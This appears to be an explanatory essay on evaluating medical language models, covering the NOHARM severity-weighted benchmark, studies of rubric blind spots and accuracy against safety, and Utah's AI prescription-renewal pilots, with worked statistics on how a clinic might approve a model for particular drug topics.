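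Missing knowledge mattered much more on OGCaReBench. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 82.2% when it received five case reports found by a search program, and to 89.8% when it received the report on which the question was based. The large gain from that report isn't surprising, because it contains the answer and Lee and colleagues deliberately chose reports that other articles rarely cited. The experiment shows that GPT-5.2 lacked or couldn't recall many rare facts, but it doesn't explain why neurology was harder than other specialties.

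The number of open-access case reports that Lee and colleagues collected for each specialty is a rough measure of available text. Neurology had 1,872, more than dentistry, obstetrics and gynecology, pediatrics or oncology, but the nine models' average accuracy was still lower in neurology than in any of those four.

Across all 11 specialties, the rank correlation between the number of case reports and GPT-5.2's accuracy is −0.1, essentially no relationship. For the average accuracy of the nine models, it is about 0.55. The second correlation fits the scarce-text explanation, but with only 11 specialties it could be due to chance. Case reports are also a small part of the text models are trained on.

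Extra medical training has had mixed effects. On the Spanish exam, the medical model MedGemma-27B was less accurate than the general-purpose Gemma-3-27B in 13 of 18 specialties. But on *MEDSYN*, medical models averaged 64.1% in cardiology and respiratory medicine, compared with 60.0% for proprietary models. Neither result directly tests whether more training text helps in a model's weakest specialties, because medical training may add little text about them.

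Models plausibly miss rare facts because little training text covers them, but the evidence doesn't show that this determines which specialties are weakest. Researchers could test this on a model with public training data by counting the text on each specialty, adding more on some of the weak ones, and checking whether accuracy rises more in those specialties than in others.

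## NOHARM: counting errors by the harm they could do

Two specialties with the same accuracy can carry different risks. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in both dermatology and cardiology. In nine of its ten dermatology errors, it recommends a cream that won't help, and in the other it dismisses a melanoma. In six of its ten cardiology errors, it tells a patient to stop a drug that prevents strokes. The model therefore makes six times as many dangerous errors in cardiology. If its cardiology accuracy rose to 95% but four of the five remaining errors were of this kind, it would still make four times as many dangerous errors there as in dermatology.

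Exam questions also can't measure omissions. A model that picks the right drug from a list gets full marks, although in practice it might have left out the blood test needed to use the drug safely.

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) is meant to measure how severe errors are and how much harm comes from leaving something out. A research network at Stanford and Harvard published it in December 2025 and revised it twice in 2026.

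### From a consultation to a list of rated actions

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024, in which a primary-care doctor sent a specialist a written question about a patient. The researchers chose ten cases from each of ten specialties: allergy, cardiology, dermatology, endocrinology, gastroenterology, hematology, infectious diseases, nephrology, neurology and pulmonology. They changed details that could identify a patient and kept a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and its recommendations.

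The researchers then used eight language models to generate a list of things a doctor might do in each case. This produced 17,278 good and bad actions, such as ordering a blood count or prescribing a particular dose of prednisone. Merging duplicates left 4,249, or about 42 per case.

Three physicians rated each action independently, for a total of 12,747 ratings. The scale runs from 1 to 9 and combines how appropriate the action is with how much harm an error could do:

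| Rating | Meaning | Error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | The doctor should do this | Leaving it out (omission) | Severe, moderate, mild |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3, 2, 1 | The doctor should not do this | Recommending it (commission) | Mild, moderate, severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating. Otherwise it drops to moderate.

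According to ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the benchmark's public repository, a model reads the case and writes a management plan in its own words. Other language models then match the plan to the rated actions. On 1,410 such judgments, the automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 compared with 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

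### Scoring one case

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. She turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. She has since recovered, and her next dose is due in two weeks. She wants to continue treatment, and her doctor asks whether she can.

GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, contacting the oncologist and urgently referring the patient to an allergist. The grader found no errors in this advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving drugs to reduce the reaction, then going ahead with the infusion at a slower rate.

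The main score in the latest version is a severity-weighted F1, which gives mild errors a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24. Precision is the weighted share of a model's matched recommendations that are appropriate, and recall is the weighted share of appropriate actions that the model recommended.

To illustrate the weights, suppose the case had only four appropriate actions, with invented severities and a total weight of 41: holding the dose (severe if omitted, weight 24), referral to an allergist (moderate, 8), telling the patient when to go to the emergency department (moderate, 8), and routine blood tests (mild, 1). A plan that omits only the blood tests has a precision of 1 and a recall of 40/41. A plan that omits only the instruction to hold the dose has a recall of 17/41.

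| Plan | Ordinary F1 | Severity-weighted F1 | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four actions | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Leaves out the blood tests | 86% | 99% | 0 |
| Leaves out holding the dose | 86% | 59% | 1 |
| Leaves out holding the dose and recommends the infusion | 75% | 41% | 2 |

The second and third plans have the same ordinary F1 score. The calculation in the last row uses a weight of 24 for the infusion and leaves out NOHARM's special rules for mutually exclusive actions.

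The score is sensitive to a single physician's opinion. If one of the three had given "hold the dose" a rating of 8 instead of 9, its weight would fall from 24 to 8, and the third plan's score would rise from 59% to 81%.

The researchers tried many combinations of weights and chose a set for which small changes barely affected the ranking of models. They did not base the weights on evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

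### The December 2025 results

The first version tested 31 models on the 100 cases. In up to 22.2% of cases, following a model's advice could have caused severe harm. Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors.

The models made between 11.8 and 40.1 severe errors per 100 cases. Always recommending no action would result in 29, fewer than the worst models made. Those 29 include every possible severe omission, so the model with 40.1 must have made at least 11 of its errors per 100 cases by recommending something harmful.

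Safety scores correlated with existing tests of general ability and medical knowledge at 0.61 to 0.64, so differences on those tests account for only 37% to 41% of the variation in safety (the square of the correlation). The best models scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than generalist physicians (95% interval 7.0 to 12.5).

The June 2026 revision found, more specifically, that safety tracked performance on other benchmarks across the full range of models but not among the strongest ones. Part of this drop is expected, because when models have similar scores on a test, small random differences make up more of the variation and the correlation falls, even if the underlying relationship is unchanged.

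A test can't rank the safety of systems that all get nearly everything right, and MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark, has nearly reached that point. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported that OpenEvidence's Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA in September 2026.

### What changed in 2026

The researchers added ten variants of each case, with changes that shouldn't affect the right advice, such as adding an irrelevant past illness. This brought the number of tasks to 1,100. The July version also tested four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering.

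| | December 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 31 models | 28 models | 20 models and 4 clinical tools |
| Tasks | 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Cases with possible severe harm, worst system | 22.2% | 22.6% | 24.6% |
| Omissions among severe errors | 76.6% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Each figure in the third row describes the worst system tested, so it depends on which weak models the researchers included. The row therefore doesn't show that models became more dangerous.

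The method of counting also seems to have changed. In the first version, recommending nothing led to 29 severe errors per 100 cases, so at most 29% of cases could have had one. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that recommending nothing led to severe errors in 37% of cases in the revised version. The advice is identical in both versions, so the increase must come from the cases or the scoring. In the July version, recommending nothing had more potential for harm than any of the models.

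The clinical tools generally did better than the general-purpose models. AMBOSS, which sells one of them, says its tool had the lowest rate of possible severe harm, at 2.9% of cases. If we count only the 100 original cases as independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 8%.

#### A randomized study of physicians

The revision also includes a randomized study of 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references but no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The same grader scored the physicians' and the models' plans.

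Access to AI improved the physicians' scores, but they still did worse than many AI systems alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Those who used the chatbot sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. The researchers calculated that physicians who added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans would have scored higher than the physicians or GPT-5.4 did separately.

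This comparison may be somewhat unfair to physicians. The grader often counts an action as omitted when a plan only implies it, and many of the omissions involve counseling and follow-up. A busy doctor may not write down "come back if it gets worse" but would probably say it to the patient. But the physicians and the models had nearly identical instructions to be complete, so brevity only partly excuses the omissions.

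#### Ten cases per specialty

NOHARM's main results combine all ten specialties, and it has too few cases in each to rank them reliably. If a model's advice could cause severe harm in one of the ten cardiology cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate of such advice is 2% to 40%. For three of ten cases in neurology, it is 11% to 60%. These intervals overlap too much to conclude that the model is less safe in neurology.

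Like the near-copies in the ChatGPT Health test, the variants add little information. The researchers found an intraclass correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 among versions of the same case, so each specialty's 110 tasks provide only about as much information as 12 to 18 independent ones.

Several important specialties are missing altogether, including psychiatry, pediatrics and obstetrics.

### Possible harm and actual harm

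In NOHARM, physicians judged what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly. No patient received the advice, so the researchers warn against reading the results as rates of injury. In practice, a doctor might notice that a plan lacks an obvious test, or a pharmacist might refuse a dangerous prescription. But omissions are hard to catch, because a plan with a missing step can look complete.

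For 95.5% of the actions that were clearly right or wrong, the physicians' ratings of appropriateness were within two points of each other. But physicians with similar training can agree because they share local habits. All the cases came from one health system, and most of the raters work in academic medical centers. The researchers assigned reviewers from different institutions to reduce this problem, but a specialist at an academic medical center may still expect tests that a rural clinic can't order. A model that suggested a workable alternative could then lose points.

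The cases also cover only part of medicine. Doctors generally use electronic consultations for puzzling problems that aren't urgent, so the results are weak evidence of how models handle emergencies such as the asthma attack that ChatGPT Health mishandled. Requiring every specialist to approve a case probably removed some questions on which experts disagree.

Eight language models proposed the actions on NOHARM's list, so an important step that none of them proposed could be missing. No system would then lose points for omitting it. If models tend to omit the same steps in one specialty, NOHARM could underestimate the danger there.

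### When accuracy rises and safety doesn't

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines how the same models perform when given different information, whereas NOHARM compares different systems. The researchers gave 34 open models 200 text-only, multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had labeled each wrong option by whether acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement. The researchers call choosing such an option a high-risk error.

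The models answered under six conditions. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of all errors that were high-risk.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | High-risk errors, share of answers | High-risk errors, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% |
| One search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
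| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| A clinician's explanation, plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| A clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |

Accuracy and safety diverge most clearly between the two kinds of search. Moving from a single search to a multi-step one raised accuracy by 2.1 points, but it also raised high-risk errors by 0.7 points. The models also became more confident in those errors, with the share of answers that were wrong, risky and stable when the researchers repeated the question rising from 5.7% to 8.0%.

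Across all six conditions, though, accuracy and safety mostly moved together. High-risk errors always made up between 40% and 47% of all errors, so a large fall in errors also meant a large fall in dangerous ones. The 0.7-point difference amounts to between one and two questions out of 200 for an average model. Accuracy therefore seems a reasonable guide to safety when the gap between two systems is large, but a poor one when it's a few points.

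Wind and colleagues also found that the condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family only 8%. This comparison exaggerates how much a hospital can gain from changing the information it supplies, because in two of the six conditions the explanations were written by a clinician who already knew the right answer. No hospital could arrange that for a new question.

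High-risk errors were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, 53% to 97% of the models made a high-risk error when given only the question. Those 15 questions are 7.5% of the benchmark but must account for at least a third of the high-risk errors in that condition. A model's confidence, measured by how consistently it gave the same answer, was little help in spotting these errors. It averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors.

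Combining models didn't reliably fix this either. When three models voted, the result was on average slightly worse than the best of the three on both accuracy and high-risk errors, partly because all three sometimes chose the same wrong option. NOHARM found that having one model review another's plan worked better, especially if the two came from different companies and the final reviewer was strong. Most of NOHARM's severe errors are omissions, so review may work better because a reviewer can add a step that the first model forgot, which a vote between fixed options can't do.

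### Errors that scoring criteria miss

Weighting errors by severity works only if the grader notices them. To test this, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took replies written by OpenAI's o3 to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, and had another model insert one error while leaving the rest unchanged. There were 13 types of error, including wrong doses, wrong treatments and missed contraindications. They scored the original and altered replies against the benchmark's own criteria.

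The most common outcome on all three benchmarks was a tie. In one illustration, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scores almost the same as the safe original.

Farrow and colleagues counted 1 for each pair in which the original answer scored higher, 0.5 for each tie and 0 when the damaged answer scored higher, then averaged these values. The average is 1 for perfect criteria and 0.5 for useless ones. HealthBench had the highest average, at only 0.599. A benchmark would get about that average if, for example, the original scored higher in 25% of pairs, lower in 5% and the same in 70%. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, perhaps because it has about two criteria per question, compared with HealthBench's eleven.

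The criteria often caught under-triage and wrong treatments but mostly missed wrong doses and thresholds, such as an incorrect blood-pressure target. This is because a physician writing criteria for a case of chest pain will naturally include "tells the patient to seek emergency care", but would have to guess in advance which of many numbers a model might get wrong.

Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the artificial error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Their agreement was among the strongest for errors in doses and thresholds. Artificial errors may be easier or harder to detect than the ones models make naturally, and some of o3's original answers may also have contained errors.

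This pattern could distort a comparison of specialties. A model could score higher than it deserves where the worst mistakes involve exact doses, as in chemotherapy, because the criteria would catch fewer of its mistakes there than in a specialty where the main danger is delay.

NOHARM may partly have the same problem, although Farrow and colleagues didn't test it. Its list of actions includes specific doses, but a plan with the right drug at a different dose gets half credit. Unless the list also includes the dangerous dose as an action to avoid, a plan with a large overdose could get the same half credit as one with a harmless variation.

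Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add a criterion for each type of error. This helped with some types, catching 62% of wrong treatments and 91% of invented evidence, but the grader also flagged real studies as invented, particularly recent ones. The second was to check every claim in an answer against search results. In 380 pairs that had tied, this check flagged the inserted error about 78% of the time. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and no one has checked how many of those claims were wrong.

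## Deciding whether a model is safe for one clinical area

Checks like these can find dangerous errors, but someone must still decide how many to tolerate, and for which patients. Utah faced this decision when it let an AI chatbot made by Doctronic renew prescriptions. The chatbot began taking requests from residents in January 2026. State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe, so Utah waived some of its own rules for the pilot (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

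### What the contract allows

Doctronic's system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. These terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed in October 2025.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician.

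The contract lists 192 drugs in nine classes. The largest are inflammation and pain, with 50 drugs, and cardiovascular disease, with 42; the smallest is blood clot prevention, with five. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

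The last exclusion is less clear than it sounds. The same memo mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug, and liver tests as relevant to statins, yet the list includes metformin and several statins. Press reports have also described the exclusions imprecisely. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the pilot leaves out pain management drugs, but the list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib.

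### Two versions of the 250

The contract requires a physician to review every renewal for the first 250 patients in total before it reaches the pharmacy. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, also says 250 patients, but Fortune (2026) reported 250 renewals per medication category, and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported 250 in each drug class. With nine classes, the press figure would mean 2,250 reviews.

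If all 250 renewals are safe, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/250, or 1.2%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. Among 10,000 patients, a 1.2% failure rate would mean 120 unsafe renewals.

The limit for a single class could be much higher. If requests were spread evenly over the 192 drugs, only about seven of the first 250 patients would be taking one of the five anti-clotting drugs. Seven safe renewals would be compatible with a failure rate of 35%. Some of these drugs are common, so the real number may be larger, but the contract doesn't guarantee that the first 250 patients will include anyone taking them.

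Even 250 reviews per class could miss a weak topic, because some classes are very broad. The inflammation and pain class includes ten asthma drugs, as well as muscle relaxants, cough medicine and a treatment for skin pigmentation. A system could handle the painkillers well and still renew an inhaler for someone whose asthma is getting dangerously worse.

For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review each renewal after the system has issued it, so a patient could take an unsafe drug before a physician checks the renewal. If all 1,250 renewals were safe, the overall limit would fall to 0.24%. After those 1,000 patients, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

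### What has happened since January

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its system and physicians above "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses.

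On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) still asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it started. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That is a good argument for continuing the first phase, but it doesn't show whether the system would be safe without the review.

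Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. A second physician then reviewed those, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved.

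The 97% agreement rate is generous because a second physician looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new symptom, a reviewer might have had no way to know. Omissions of this kind made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

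TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report these percentages without the number of cases or a breakdown by drug. If there were 250 cases, for example, the system would have recommended 180 renewals, including about five that neither physician approved. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of recommended renewals that neither approved would be 1% to 6%.

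Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The state has also started an independent evaluation, and it approved three more pilots in October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

#### Rules for particular drugs

The state's May 2026 memo treats some drugs as riskier than others. It proposes these changes:

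| Drugs | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and other drugs for irregular heartbeat | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, new drugs and planned procedures before each refill; require current lab results, a physician visit at about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year after that |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at 60 days and then every three months |
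| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at 90 days |

In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, officials report removing one drug. It was probably flecainide.

These rules come from clinicians' knowledge of the drugs, not from errors found in the pilot. That is sensible when a topic has too few cases to measure, but it can leave gaps. For example, the proposal doesn't mention ticagrelor, another anti-clotting drug on the list.

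### Choosing the task and the limit

Utah tested the system on many kinds of renewal together. A clinic could instead approve a model one topic at a time. Suppose a clinic is considering a model that gets 97% of questions right on a general medical benchmark.

The clinic should first name the task, the patients and the topic. For example, "renewing an unchanged blood-pressure prescription for an adult who isn't pregnant and has seen a doctor in the past year" is specific enough to test, while "handling prescriptions" is too vague.

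Evidence about one task may not apply to another. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cited a company study in which its system's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Urgent care involves choosing a treatment for a new problem, whereas renewing a prescription depends on noticing that an existing treatment has become unsafe. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a newer pilot in which a system from Nolla Health chooses a patient's first acne treatment, with three stages of physician review. Good results on renewals would be weak evidence that such a system chooses first treatments well.

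Next, the clinic needs a limit on severe errors, which here means renewing a drug that a clinician should have stopped because it could seriously injure the patient. Suppose late renewals seriously harm 2% of the clinic's patients and the model would halve that, sparing one patient in 100. If every severe error caused serious harm, a model with a severe error rate above 1% would do more harm than good. On these assumptions, the clinic sets its limit at 1%.

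Doctronic's contract specifies what the company must measure but sets no pass marks. For a narrower pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does set them, requiring Legion, whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions, to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

Those pass marks apply to the observed rate, so a system can pass partly by chance. Legion could pass with up to four disagreements in 250 requests, or 1.6%, but the upper end of the Wilson interval is then 4.0%, twice the rate the rule appears to allow. With nine disagreements in the next 1,000 requests, the upper end is 1.7%. These rates include harmless disagreements as well as dangerous errors, but a system could also meet a limit on severe errors partly by chance.

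### Testing on the clinic's own cases

The clinic then draws 1,600 past renewal requests from its own files, each from a different patient. It uses its own cases because a model can do much worse on unfamiliar notes, as DocReader did. For each request, two clinicians independently decide what should have happened, using the full record and without seeing the model's answer.

The last column gives the highest plausible rate of severe errors. At that rate, a result at least as good as the one observed would occur only 5% of the time. For a topic with no errors, the rule of three approximates this rate.

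| Topic | Cases | Severe errors | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 800 | 2 | 0.25% | 0.8% |
| Cholesterol | 600 | 1 | 0.17% | 0.8% |
| Asthma inhalers | 150 | 0 | 0% | 2.0% |
| Blood thinners | 50 | 3 | 6.0% | 15% |
| All | 1,600 | 6 | 0.38% | 0.7% |

The model passes overall, since its severe error rate of 0.7% is below the clinic's 1% limit. But half of its severe errors involve blood thinners, which make up only 3% of the cases. A clinic that looked only at the overall rate would approve the model for a topic in which it made a severe error about once in every 17 cases.

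The model qualifies for blood pressure and cholesterol but fails on blood thinners, where even the observed error rate is six times the limit. It made no errors on asthma, but 150 cases are too few to rule out an error rate of 2%. The clinic should keep a physician in charge of asthma renewals until it has tested about 150 more cases, and then approve the model for asthma only if it still hasn't made a severe error.

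Comparing the limit with the observed error rate instead would have meant approving the model for asthma immediately. It would also mean approving the model for a topic after one question if its first answer was correct, since the observed error rate would be zero.

### Requests outside the approved topics

Approving a model for two topics is useful only if requests about other topics go elsewhere. Requests don't arrive sorted by topic, and a system that sorts them will make mistakes.

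Suppose the clinic gets 10,000 requests a year, of which 300 are for blood thinners. At the observed error rate of 6%, the model would make 18 severe errors if it handled all 300. If a filter sends 95% of these requests to a physician, only 15 reach the model, and the expected number of severe errors falls to about one. An imperfect filter can therefore prevent most of the harm, provided the requests it misses aren't unusually dangerous.

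Prescription renewals are relatively easy to sort because the drug's name is on the bottle. A list of approved drugs is safer than relying on the model to recognize when it should decline, because the models in the heart registry study rarely did.

However, a drug's name doesn't identify every patient at risk. Someone who asks to renew lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, may recently have become pregnant, and the drug can harm a fetus. The system shouldn't handle this patient's request, even though it falls under an approved topic. A record of dispensed drugs is unlikely to reveal the pregnancy, so the system has to ask. Legion's system must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a severe side effect. The hypothetical clinic would need similar rules for each approved topic and would have to test whether the model follows them.

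Referring too many patients is also a problem because it takes up physicians' time, and patients may give up if they have to wait. Physicians judged 31% of the Doctronic system's referrals overly cautious, or about 9% of all requests. Utah's officials welcomed this caution in a new system, but the clinic should still track how long referred patients wait and how many never get an answer.

### Testing again after an update

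An approval applies to the version the clinic tested. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Doing so could reduce unnecessary referrals, but it would change the system physicians had been reviewing. Some of the newly approved renewals might be unsafe, and the earlier 91% agreement rate wouldn't include them.

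A small change to a model can greatly affect its performance on particular topics, as TietAI found when it added one rule to its medical assistant. Michelle Mello, a health policy professor at Stanford, is concerned that companies may significantly change a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again, according to TechTarget.

Occasional reviews find such problems slowly. Suppose the clinic handles 1,000 renewals a month and a physician checks 5% of them, or 50. If an update raises the severe error rate from 0.2% to 1%, the chance that those 50 include even one severe error is only about 40%.

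The clinic should run each new version of the model on its stored test cases before patients use it. Clinicians then need to review only the answers that changed, so a full retest takes them fairly little time. The clinic should also add recent cases regularly. Otherwise, a developer could gradually fit the model to the old ones, and the test wouldn't cover new drugs or new treatment guidelines.

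### What regulators ask for

Utah's contract requires monthly reports of how often physicians agreed with the system's approvals and refusals. It doesn't require those rates by drug or drug class, so the reports could fail to show a topic where the system does poorly. For the longer term, the state's slides for the medical board list several possible forms of oversight. One resembles a physician's license, with a supervised "digital residency", and another would monitor a model throughout its use.

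The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In July, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency had signaled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. For devices the FDA does review, its January 2025 draft guidance recommends that makers describe the intended use and report performance for subgroups of patients. Under separate guidance, makers can seek advance approval for planned updates by specifying what will change and how they will test it.

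The EU AI Act has similar requirements for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. The instructions for these systems must state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Under a July 2026 amendment, these requirements apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028.

Neither the FDA guidance nor the EU law sets a maximum error rate for a clinical topic. Both focus more on groups of patients, such as age groups, than on kinds of question. A company could report good results for men and women of every age without revealing that its model answers questions about blood thinners badly. A hospital that wants scores by topic will probably have to request them or run its own tests.

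### Comparing the model with clinicians

A fixed limit of 1% may be unfair if clinicians don't meet it either. Clinicians also do better on some topics than others, and the alternative to a model is usually a busy clinician who also makes mistakes.

Utah's memo argues that although Doctronic's system doesn't need a patient's full record, clinicians also make many decisions without one. Covering physicians often approve refills from a queue with little review of recent tests. In Utah, a pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. But the medical board argues that each refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

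The two sides disagree partly because the board describes how physicians should handle a refill, while the memo describes how they often do. Actual practice is the better comparison for deciding whether the model would make patients worse off. But the memo also acknowledges that emergency doctors can examine a patient and pharmacists may know theirs, while a chatbot can do neither, and that a full record matters most in long-term illness, the pilot's main target.

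According to the slides, physicians agreed with the system's recommendations about as often as they agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the system is safe, because physicians and a model can all miss a problem that appears only in a record none of them has seen.

A fairer test would give clinicians and the model the same cases, with the time and information that clinicians normally have. Other experts would grade both sets of decisions without knowing which were the model's. Suppose the clinic's physicians made 4 severe errors on the 50 blood-thinner cases and the model made 3. The model would no longer look unusually dangerous, but 50 cases are too few to show that it's as safe as the physicians. If both had error rates of 6% on separate sets of cases, each set would need about 760 cases to rule out the model's error rate being 2 percentage points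 higher. Using the same cases for both could reduce that number.

If physicians do make severe errors in 8% of blood-thinner renewals, the clinic has a problem whether or not it buys the model. Letting the model take over would leave the error rate roughly the same, and the process would still be dangerous. It might be better to have the model check the physicians' decisions, or to require a recent blood test before anyone renews the drug.

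### The cost of waiting

Keeping a useful tool from patients can also harm them. Utah's memo cites estimates that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year, and that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Requiring a full medical record before each renewal could exclude many of the people who most need an easier way to renew a prescription.

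A renewal system can prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, another Doctronic founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who can't afford the drug, and faster renewals won't help them much. Utah had no robust evidence of benefits when it published its three-month update because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

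Approving topics separately lets a clinic be cautious without withholding the model from every patient. Blood pressure and cholesterol make up 88% of the invented clinic's test cases. If its future requests have the same mix, most patients can use the model while physicians handle the rest. Those physicians need to respond quickly, since a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. In Utah, patients whose requests the system rejects can get a free video visit with a doctor, according to Axios.

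#### Patients who use the system

Testing a model on a clinic's past cases can't fully predict what will happen when patients use it themselves. The clinic's files contain details that a nurse or doctor thought to ask about, while a patient typing into a chatbot may forget to mention a drug, misunderstand a question or leave out a symptom to avoid a delay.

A trial period in which physicians approve every renewal is therefore a valuable next step and the strongest part of Utah's design. It tests the system on real patients' messages while limiting the risk to those patients. To find omissions, some reviewers should also call the patient or read the full record instead of relying on the chatbot's summary.

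Patients who volunteer early may differ from those who come later. Utah acknowledges in its memo that the pilot's users select themselves in unknown ways. If most early users are healthy people with one stable prescription, their results will make the system look safer than it would be for older patients who take ten drugs. The invented clinic could count how many trial patients fall into each group and wait until it has enough patients with complicated cases. It could also follow a random sample of patients for several months after their renewals, including those whose renewals the model and the physician both approved, to look for unexpected harm.
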